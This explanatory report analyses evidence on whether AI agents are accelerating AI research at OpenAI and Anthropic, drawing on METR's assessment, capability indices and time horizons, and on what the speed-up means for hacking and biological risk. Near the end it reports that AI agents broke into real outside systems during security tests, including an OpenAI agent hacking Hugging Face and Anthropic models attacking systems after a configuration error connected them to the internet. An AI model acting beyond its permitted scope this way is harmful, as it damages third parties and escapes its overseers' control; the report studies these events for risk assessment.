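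In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson estimates the growth rate given in the title. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, calls the sums "compute bills", but they are usage valued at list prices, and OpenAI's own costs may be much lower. Usage also measures research inputs rather than output, and it rises when researchers switch to a more expensive model or set several agents to work on the same problem.

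Agents have changed some everyday work at OpenAI. Fewer researchers now ask for help in one of its main technical support channels, and one team has stopped holding help sessions because so few people came. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since records began in January 2025, though OpenAI also had many more chips by then. High-level planning is still a minimal share of the text agents produce.

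### How often OpenAI's agents finish a task unaided

OpenAI uses an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would take a person and whether the agent completed it. In October, agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

Success rates varied widely by kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

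Suppose a researcher gives an agent a task that takes three hours by hand, spends half an hour writing instructions and checking the result, and does the whole task by hand if the agent fails. At March's success rate of 23%, the average task takes 2.8 hours of the researcher's time, which saves almost nothing. At 46% it takes 2.1 hours, so the researcher works 1.4 times as fast. Doubling the success rate can therefore turn an agent that is barely worth using into one that is clearly useful. The researcher works only 1.1 times as fast at a success rate of 25%, and 2.7 times as fast at 79%.

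Real failures often set work back less than this, because a researcher can correct the agent and let it continue. In OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention.

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate. The figures understate the models' progress if researchers gave agents harder work as the models improved, and overstate it if researchers learned to avoid tasks that agents tend to fail. The September analysis also left out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. These tasks may be unusual, since success is harder to judge on a vague research task than on a bug fix.

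### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

Naam compares these internal records with benchmark estimates of time horizons. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimate is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal time horizon for equivalent models, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September 2026, Naam extrapolates a benchmark time horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times the estimate for OpenAI. This implies OpenAI's agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

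The 12-minute figure is consistent with OpenAI's published rates. Fitting METR's formula to the two October figures, with the middle of each band as the task length, gives an 80% time horizon of about 16 minutes. This is only a rough check, because 16 minutes is well below the range of task lengths in the data.

The benchmark evidence is weaker. Naam extrapolated the 26.7 hours from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the past relationship between those scores and METR's results. METR did not measure it. METR's old task suite was unreliable above 16 hours even at 50% success, so the estimate is well beyond the range that suite could test.

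METR and OpenAI also define a task's length and its success differently. METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI estimates the human effort needed for work that its own researchers assign. If newcomers take three times as long, as in the earlier example, a one-hour task in OpenAI's data would count as three hours in METR's. Unlike some real requests, METR's tasks are also possible to complete and clearly described.

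Impossible or unclear requests have an especially large effect at an 80% success threshold. If 15% of real requests fail for these reasons regardless of length, the agent has to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On GPT-5's curve, that would make its 80% time horizon about 5.5 times shorter with no change in its ability. Together with the threefold difference in speed, this would explain a 17-fold gap, leaving only a factor of two of Naam's 33-fold gap unexplained. The 15% and the threefold difference are assumptions, but neither is extreme.

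Naam also argues that real performance is improving much more slowly than forecasts predicted. Whether it is also depends on the success rate chosen. In the same rough fit to OpenAI's data, the 80% time horizon grew only from 13 minutes in March to 16 in October, while the 50% time horizon grew from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. That is slower than the doubling every 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues found on METR's tasks, but faster than METR's original trend of doubling every seven months.

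Naam's comparison is therefore not like for like, and it doesn't show that METR overstated agents' abilities 33-fold. It is good evidence that agents can't yet be left to work alone on most research tasks that match their benchmark time horizons in length. If a forecast assumes they can, a constant 33-fold gap would delay its predictions by about five doublings, which is 18 months at METR's current rate or 25 months at the rate in OpenAI's data. If the gap keeps widening, the delay will be longer.

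## Whether AI progress has sped up, and how much is due to AI

Faster research brings dangerous capabilities closer only if the models then improve faster. Checking this requires a score that can compare models released over several years. A single benchmark is rarely useful for that long, because the best models soon answer nearly all its questions correctly.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining many benchmarks. The task is like comparing pupils who sat different exams. A pupil with 70% on a hard exam may be better than one with 90% on an easy exam, and the results of pupils who sat both make it possible to estimate how much harder one was. Epoch AI's method estimates an ability *θ* for each model, and a difficulty *b* and a steepness *a* for each benchmark, choosing the values that best match the models' actual results:

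expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a* × (*θ* − *b*)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get half the questions right. If *a* is 1, a model should score 73% when its ability is one unit above the difficulty and 88% when it is two units above. Epoch AI then rescales the units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

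Anthropic has its own version, AECI, which adds many internal benchmarks and the company's unreleased models. Its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones.

Analysts measure acceleration by fitting one straight line to the scores over time before a chosen date and another after it, then dividing the second slope by the first. Anthropic's models gained about 15 AECI points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards, so by this measure their progress became 1.9 times as fast.

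The ratio is the same whatever the size of the units, but it assumes that a point represents the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale. If each point gained since October 2025 represented 30% less improvement than an earlier one, the true ratio would be about 1.3. The ratio also depends on the choice of date, especially when few models come after that date.

### The acceleration of 2024

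Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for each measure, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It tested how well each curve predicted the results of models released in the following six months, then added the next model to the data and repeated the test. Curves that bend to fit chance variation do badly on this test.

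Progress had sped up on three of the measures. Two separate lines predicted this progress best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. The reasoning models started higher and then improved roughly two to three times as fast. Other accelerating curves predicted individual measures nearly as well, so it is unclear from the data whether progress switched once to a faster steady pace or has kept accelerating.

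WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not focused on in recent training. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. Epoch AI warns that the other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. This makes both fields well suited to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

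This acceleration began in 2024, before Claude Code existed, so today's coding agents can't have caused it. New training methods were apparently enough to double the pace of progress. Coding agents were much better by late 2025, when Anthropic's models began improving faster, but the timing alone is weak evidence that agents caused the speedup.

### The Mythos Preview jump

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. On the graph in Anthropic's system card, the AECI score rises from about 153 for Opus 4.6 to about 161 for Mythos Preview. At the earlier pace of just under 16 points a year, that increase would have taken six months.

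The size of the acceleration depended heavily on where Anthropic placed the break. With the break at Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a factor of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28, but that figure depends almost entirely on one model.

Anthropic wrote that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". It had interviewed the people behind the advances, who had worked without significant help from the weaker models of the time. The company gave outside reviewers more information but didn't publish the details, which it called research-sensitive. If Anthropic was right, the jump was evidence of faster progress but not of AI speeding up research.

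Another possible explanation was the model's size. Mythos Preview belonged to a new class above Opus, and Todd cautioned that it was a single data point, perhaps the result of an increase in training computation that Anthropic couldn't sustain. A one-time increase in size raises the score without making later models improve faster. Ryan Greenblatt guessed that training Mythos Preview took about 10²⁷ operations, which roughly fits the industry's long-term trend but may still have been an unusually big step for Anthropic.

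Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend. This was only weak evidence for a one-time jump, because Opus 4.7 came too soon to benefit much from research done with Mythos Preview and belonged to the smaller class of models. Anthropic's best models could have been improving faster while its smaller ones stayed on trend.

Data on unreleased models later made a one-time jump less likely. Mowshowitz thinks the public models can validly be read as showing a jump in scores at Mythos Preview and growth at the old rate otherwise, but the internal models in METR's data don't fit that reading. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's system cards estimated the acceleration at 1.5 or more, then at about 1.7, before METR estimated it at 1.9 with the newest internal models.

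AI progress may have both jumped and sped up. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fit the data quite well. The fit relies partly on a guess about which of METR's unnamed models belong to the Mythos class. If the fit is right, 1.9 overstates the lasting acceleration, because part of the rise came from a change in model size that Anthropic may not repeat every year.

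### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of two and a half METR staff working full time examined Anthropic's records. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR's staff saw scores for unreleased models but didn't test those models themselves. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

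METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the team, but not all, agreed with this judgement. AP (2026) reported more broadly that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR is unsure how far the gain extends beyond well-specified tasks.

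| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other choices of method | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| AECI, models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2×, with 1.3× or 3× unsurprising |

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the 95% interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumption about how difficulty varies across tasks, which changes how much improvement a point represents. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The wider range is therefore a better guide to what AECI alone can establish, and its lower end would mean almost no acceleration.

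METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 could be an overestimate. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Including those other models could then distort the comparison, which would be a reason to prefer the figure for Anthropic alone.

Time horizons don't clearly confirm that AI progress has sped up. The time horizon of Anthropic's models doubled about every 3.9 months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, then every 2.6 months or faster from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview. The later rate is at least 1.5 times the earlier one, but this ratio is very uncertain because the estimate for Opus 4.5 is so imprecise. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is longer than the 89 days (about 2.9 months) that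 METR had estimated in January for models since 2024. This isn't strong evidence against an acceleration, because METR changed its tasks between the two estimates.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's models used to improve by one unit a year and now improve by two, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra unit, and without it the models would improve by 1.2 units a year. METR stresses that the estimate is subjective and substantially uncertain. It thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the faster trend began.

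Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause of the speed-up. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. The staff also described early signs that AI could soon make important contributions to model training by itself, but METR judged that AI couldn't yet do this in the most important parts of training. The speed-up that METR attributes to AI therefore comes mainly from people doing research with agents' help.

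### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed evidence included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, and could tell readers where a redaction mattered.

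Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other developers go faster. That is plausible, since competitors could use a list of the methods that had sped Anthropic up. But outsiders can't tell whether the removed evidence would have convinced them. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

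Readers can examine the AECI trend, but METR's case for attributing most of it to AI depends on evidence they haven't seen. METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The 80% figure is best treated as the opinion of well-informed people, and deserves less weight than the finding that AECI scores have risen faster.

The public version of Anthropic's August risk report said that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, Brinsa reports. The company considered a higher figure plausible but thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. Readers of the public version could not tell whether the factor was that close to 2 or much lower, such as 1.2.

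Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety work, before METR reached a conclusion about it. One member of METR's team received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during this period, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions. METR's conclusions would be easier to trust if a second evaluator had the same access, though none of this shows that METR softened them.

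### How much faster researchers would need to work

Cotra estimates that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers 4 to 9 times as productive at first and about 10 times as productive after several months. She assumes that doubling the pace requires algorithms to improve 2 to 3 times as fast, and that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. She took no part in her METR colleagues' assessment and hadn't seen the redacted evidence.

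Cotra also assumes that if AECI scores rise twice as fast, effective compute is growing twice as fast. That holds only if each point always takes the same proportional increase in effective compute, and a new training method could change the relationship. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) notes that researchers often estimate effective compute from how well a model predicts text, which misses improvements such as reasoning. For its survey of forecasters, METR instead defined effective compute by how an imagined panel of experts would judge models' relative economic value. The experts surveyed gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple in speed by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. Cotra's calculation would be better supported if someone had measured Anthropic's models this way.

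The result also depends on how large the acceleration is and how much of it AI caused. The table gives the uplift in research labour needed at the start of a faster period. Greenblatt's weights are still 0.55 for labour and two thirds for algorithms.

| Acceleration and AI's share | Pace from AI alone | Labour uplift, equal weights | Labour uplift, Greenblatt's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4×, 80% from AI | 1.32× | 2.7× | 2.0× |
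| 2×, 80% from AI | 1.8× | 6.8× | 4.2× |
| 2×, all from AI | 2× | 9× | 5.3× |
| 3×, 80% from AI | 2.6× | 18× | 9.3× |

METR would not be surprised by the lowest row, or by something close to the top row, which implies an uplift of only 2 to 3. Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 for the second quarter would match the top row. Kwa's formula gives 6.7 for the third quarter, which is close to the second row if the two quarters' figures are comparable. Code output is therefore consistent with either a small acceleration or a doubling.

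Keeping up the faster pace is much harder than starting it. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, even steady progress required research staff and experimental computing power to triple each year. If algorithms improve three times as fast for three months, they make nine months' progress and end up six months ahead of schedule. Because the effort required triples each year, research six months further along takes 1.7 times as much. Continuing at triple speed therefore takes 3 × 1.7, or 5.2, times the effort that the trend would provide by then. If computing power stays on trend and labour has half the weight, the labour uplift has to be the square of 5.2, which is 27. After six months at triple speed, it would have to be 81.

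With Greenblatt's weights, the figures are about 11 after three months and 24 after six. Cotra's estimate of 10 is below all of these, although she says much higher or lower values are plausible. An uplift of 27 or more is hard to reconcile with reports from Anthropic's staff. Either AI has sped up progress by much less than a factor of two, or something besides research labour has helped, such as more experiments or a training method that yields more progress for the same effort.

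Cotra points out that her estimate of 10 is close to Anthropic staff's own estimates. In informal Slack polls answered with emoji reactions, staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October. METR considers the polls very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised the survey in Anthropic's February risk report, citing the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. If staff overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.5, as developers did in METR's 2025 trial, the average would fall to 8. The polls also cover people's speed on their own tasks rather than the value of the company's research. They suggest that agents helped much more in October than in March, but they can't confirm an uplift of 10.

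### More computing power for experiments

METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training computation. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that METR did not rule out faster growth in computing power for experiments. When agents make experiments easier to write, a company has a strong incentive to provide more chips to run them.

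This could greatly reduce the labour uplift needed. With Greenblatt's weights, a labour uplift of 2.5 makes algorithms improve 1.66 times as fast (2.5^0.55) if computing power for experiments stays on trend. If Anthropic also gives its researchers 2.5 times as much computing power as the trend would provide, algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, exactly enough to double overall progress. Kwa's central estimate would then be compatible with an initial doubling, although sustaining it would still take more of both inputs.

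Using the same weights, Tadepalli attributes 44 percentage points of METR's 80% to AI and 36 to computing power, leaving the remaining 20% unexplained. In the interviews, one researcher reported no longer being held up by code, only by ideas and computing power. That is what one would expect if agents had made experiments easier to start and chips had become the main constraint.

The estimate assumes that Anthropic could keep getting more chips at the same price. Tadepalli acknowledges that this is probably false, and calculates that AI would deserve the full 80% if the cost of additional computing power rose about 2.5-fold each time the amount doubled. In the third quarter, Anthropic paid well above its long-term rates for computing power rented at short notice, which suggests that the cost does rise. Increasing experimental computing power to 2.5 times its trend would also be an enormous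 change. If it normally triples in a year, it would have had to grow 7.5-fold. Tadepalli's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt METR's 80%, but weaker support for a figure as low as 44%.

METR and Tadepalli may partly be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought the extra chips only because agents had made experiments easy to write, progress would have been slower without AI, so it makes sense to credit AI with the whole effect. But agents alone couldn't have produced that effect with a fixed number of chips. The difference matters for forecasts because a company can move only so many chips from other work into experiments before it depends on new supply.

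Anthropic has proposed that AI companies publish how they allocate their computing power. If Anthropic released a history of how much it has used for experiments, outsiders could test Tadepalli's argument directly.

### Reinforcement learning, hiring and benchmark tuning

The simplest explanation for Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 may be that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning doubled its pace of improvement once, as it had done earlier for OpenAI. Responding to METR's report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the forum user nostalgebraist compared the two companies' scores on the public ECI. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and then stayed about constant. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025. Neither company has had two such accelerations.

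METR's public evidence doesn't rule out this explanation. The newer unreleased models make a one-time jump in scores less plausible, but nostalgebraist proposes a lasting change of pace, which would account for those models equally well. METR accepts that other causes were probably important in late 2025. If AI has since become the main cause while the overall pace has stayed near double, AI's contribution must have grown about as fast as the others faded. That could happen if the easy gains from a new training method ran out as agents got better, but readers can't check whether it did.

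The explanation has weaknesses too. Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out eight months before the faster trend began, so the company would have to have waited a long time before using the technique on a large scale. The lack of a second acceleration at OpenAI is some evidence against METR's view, since OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily. But agents overtook OpenAI's research staff in total hours worked only in June 2026, so any effect may be too recent to appear in released models.

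Hiring could have contributed, but it can't easily explain most of a doubling. With equal weights, having twice as many researchers as the trend predicts would make overall progress only 1.21 times as fast. Doubling overall progress by hiring alone would take nine times as many researchers, even if they never duplicated one another's work.

Tuning models to Anthropic's own benchmarks is also unlikely to be the main cause, because the acceleration is visible in the public ECI. But the public index has many of the same limitations, since companies train their models on the kinds of problems in benchmarks. METR also notes that models are approaching the maximum score on more of Anthropic's benchmarks, so fewer questions can distinguish the newest models. In METR's November tests, models still couldn't design evaluations that its researchers found useful. An acceleration on well-specified tasks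 may therefore exaggerate how much faster agents are learning the less structured parts of research.

If AI isn't the reason models are improving faster, there must be another explanation. Davidson argues that if extra research labour explains less of the acceleration, research effort must be producing more progress than people thought. Whichever explanation is right, a given capability will arrive sooner if the faster pace continues.

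The two explanations differ more in what they imply about future progress. If the acceleration came mainly from one training method, progress should stay near its new pace or slow down as the gains run out. If it came mainly from agents, better agents should speed up progress again, provided they improve quickly enough to offset the growing difficulty of research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Progress at well over twice the old pace, without a matching increase in chips for experiments, would be much stronger evidence of AI's role than anything Anthropic has allowed METR to publish.

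## From faster research to dangerous capabilities

A capability that was 24 months away at the old pace of progress arrives in 12 months if the pace doubles, and in about 17 months if progress is 1.4 times as fast. METR judges that Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled. If so, the wait is roughly halved for any dangerous capability that improves in step with performance on such tasks, as hacking probably comes close to doing. Biological weapons also depend on laboratory work, where faster progress on code may help much less.

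### Converting a faster pace into dates

The speedup shortens only the time that remained when the pace changed, which for Anthropic was about October 2025. If a capability was 36 months away then at the old pace, doubling the pace would bring it in 18 months, in April 2027. A forecaster who hears of the doubling in November 2026 and counts the 18 months from that date gets May 2028, which is 13 months too late because it leaves out the faster progress since October 2025.

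Forecasts that already assumed some acceleration need a smaller correction. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. At 1.3 times the old pace, the 24 months become 18.5. If the pace turns out to be double the old one, they become 12 (18.5 × 1.3 ÷ 2). Halving the 18.5 months would count the expected speed-up twice and give about 9.

A capability can also turn out to be nearer than it looked. Davidson concluded from METR's assessment that full automation of AI research is closer than expected and that companies are approaching it faster. If the remaining distance falls from 24 months of progress at the old pace to 18, and the pace doubles, the wait is 9 months. Both corrections are legitimate, because one concerns what today's models can do and the other concerns how fast they are improving. But both rest on the same partly redacted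 evidence, so if METR overestimated the speed-up, both are probably too large.

These dates are for the first model with the capability, and the public may never get to use that model. Anthropic said in August that it did not plan to release an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Keeping a model in-house delays misuse by outsiders, at least until someone steals it or another developer releases an equally capable one. It does much less to reduce dangers that arise inside the company.

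### Automated AI research and Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two ways to reach the company's threshold for automated AI research. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.

The other is "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to "observe or expect double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities. The rate must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. It must also seem likely that progress would accelerate even more if the trend continued.

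Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one, which squares the yearly growth factor of effective compute. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, so effective compute grows 9-fold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

An earlier version of the policy used the average from 2018 to early 2024 as its baseline. Anthropic estimated that average at about 35-fold a year, so the threshold required growth of roughly 1,000-fold in one year. In April 2026 the company clarified that the threshold referred to the progress of its models, not the productivity of its researchers. A month earlier, its research staff had estimated their own productivity uplift at fourfold, which would make overall progress only 1.5 times as fast in the earlier example with equal weights.

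According to Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026, AI sped up the company's research by less than a factor of 2. METR derived a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative for readers. If a capability would take 24 months to reach without the speed-up, a factor of 2 shortens that to 12 months, and a factor of 1.97 adds only about five days. A reader who assumed a factor of 1.2 would expect the capability in 20 months.

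METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but said those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Part of the difficulty was deciding what had caused the acceleration, because a company whose models improve three times as fast because it has bought more chips doesn't meet the threshold. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had started the acceleration in 2025, but believed that AI had become a key reason why it continued.

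Tests of individual models no longer help much with this decision. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning models scored too close to the maximum to be distinguished. Anthropic therefore has to rely more on trends across models, which show an acceleration only some time after it begins.

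On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before. On 10 November, in its *S-1/A-2*, it announced that it had met the threshold on expected progress. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the card concerns a single model and the filing concerns where the company's research is heading.

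Acting on expected progress makes sense when measurements arrive late. If Anthropic waited until it could confirm a doubling from benchmark scores, the research behind those scores would already be finished. But outsiders can't check an expectation. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not publish.

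Cotra goes further than Anthropic and reads METR's assessment as evidence that the company has already crossed the threshold on observed progress. That reading assumes that progress on well-specified tasks represents progress as a whole. METR was unsure to what extent this is true, so Anthropic's narrower claim has better support.

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans to do ambitious security research and systematically assess whether its models have dangerous goals. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but does not promise to adopt them on its own. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Amodei called in September for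 companies to slow how fast they improve their models. The pause that followed in November covers general release, so it may not slow research that uses the same models internally.

Doubling the pace of research is different from fully replacing researchers. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling on the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) identifies the letter's first premise as the claim that these companies are close to fully automating AI research. Four months later, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that the model did not seem close to replacing all of the company's researchers. The two statements are compatible if "close" refers to time in the letter and to ability in the system card,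 because a large gap in ability can disappear quickly when research moves twice as fast.

Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of the company's thresholds for automating and accelerating machine-learning research as not reached. In October, the forecasting service FutureSearch estimated a 31% chance that Google would report crossing one before the end of 2027. Google and Anthropic define their thresholds differently, so this doesn't show how far Google is behind Anthropic.

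If AI takes over AI research completely, the danger depends heavily on whether there is then an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating without more chips. Davidson divides the feedback loop into three stages. Better models supply more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces better models. METR's findings persuaded Davidson that better models supply much more labour than previously thought. They changed Davidson's view of the other two stages only a little, because a shortage of chips for experiments could still prevent extra labour from adding much to research effort. Davidson now considers an intelligence explosion more likely, but thinks it "could still go either way".

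### Hacking

Much of hacking is programming, so coding agents directly bring dangerous hacking capabilities closer, whether or not they speed up AI research. Success is also easy to check, because an attack either gets into the system or fails. Training that rewards successful attacks should therefore improve hacking about as readily as it improves programming.

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, but found it unclear how much better the model was at discovering them in practice. Exploiting a flaw means turning it into a working attack, which can take an expert much longer than confirming that the flaw exists. Anthropic reported ten thousand serious vulnerabilities from Project Glasswing, but the gain in discovery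 remains unclear without knowing how many of them older models would have found.

A seven-month lead over the trend could come from a one-time jump or from a lasting increase in the pace of progress, and one model's lead isn't enough to tell which. If a hacking capability was 24 months away, a seven-month jump would leave 17 months, about the same as a lasting rise to 1.4 times the old pace. For a capability 48 months away, the jump would leave 41 months and the faster pace would leave 34. Anthropic also attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research. The lead is therefore better evidence that improvements in general-purpose models carry over to hacking than that coding agents have sped up the research behind those models.

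Similarly, OpenAI announced on 7 August that it had paused parts of the development of its Astra model after internal evaluations found significant progress in both agentic coding and cybersecurity. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that the model had crossed a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. Anthropic's policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but none for hacking itself, so its formal judgements are a weaker guide to how close this danger is.

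Several AI agents broke into real systems in 2026 while companies were testing the agents. X-Risk Daily reports that in July an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that this surprised OpenAI. In response, OpenAI slowed its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models attacked outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

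These incidents are stronger evidence of ability than a benchmark score, because nobody had designed the targets to be solvable. They tell us less about what criminals can do, because the models had been instructed to attack something and public versions have safeguards that a criminal would first have to get around. Defenders can also use the same models to fix flaws before anyone exploits them. The harm therefore can't begin before the hacking capability arrives, and how soon it follows depends on who gets access first and how quickly organisations install fixes.

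### Biology

A model's advice can shorten the reading and planning in a biology project, but someone still has to do the laboratory work. Amdahl's law applies here too. If a project takes 12 months and 9 of them are laboratory work, even instant reading and planning would only cut the total to 9 months. Models can also help with the laboratory work by explaining a procedure or suggesting why an experiment failed, so the real gain could be larger, but only an experiment can show how large.

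*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 153 people without laboratory experience to work in a real laboratory with or without help from AI models. The help made no statistically significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks. This is better evidence than a written test of biological knowledge, because a model can score well on such a test without being able to guide a beginner through laboratory work. But the result doesn't rule out a modest benefit, and people with some training might make better use of the advice than novices.

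The trial is also out of date as a guide to current models. It used models from mid-2025, about 17 months before Anthropic's November judgements on Mythos 5.2. If the pace of progress doubled in October 2025, those 17 months contained about 30 months of progress at the old rate. Trials with people in laboratories take months to run and report, so their results go out of date sooner when progress is faster.

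Anthropic's policy sets two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use existing kinds of weapons with catastrophic potential. The higher threshold covers new weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. A model reaches it if it could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom even a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

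In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. This doesn't contradict the trial, because the model was more than a year newer and a company may apply safeguards before it has proof they are needed. In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden change.

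Safeguards can fail without any change in a model's abilities. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes how the company raised its estimate of the risk from existing kinds of weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. Neither coding agents nor faster research contributed to that increase.

### Why faster progress may carry over unevenly

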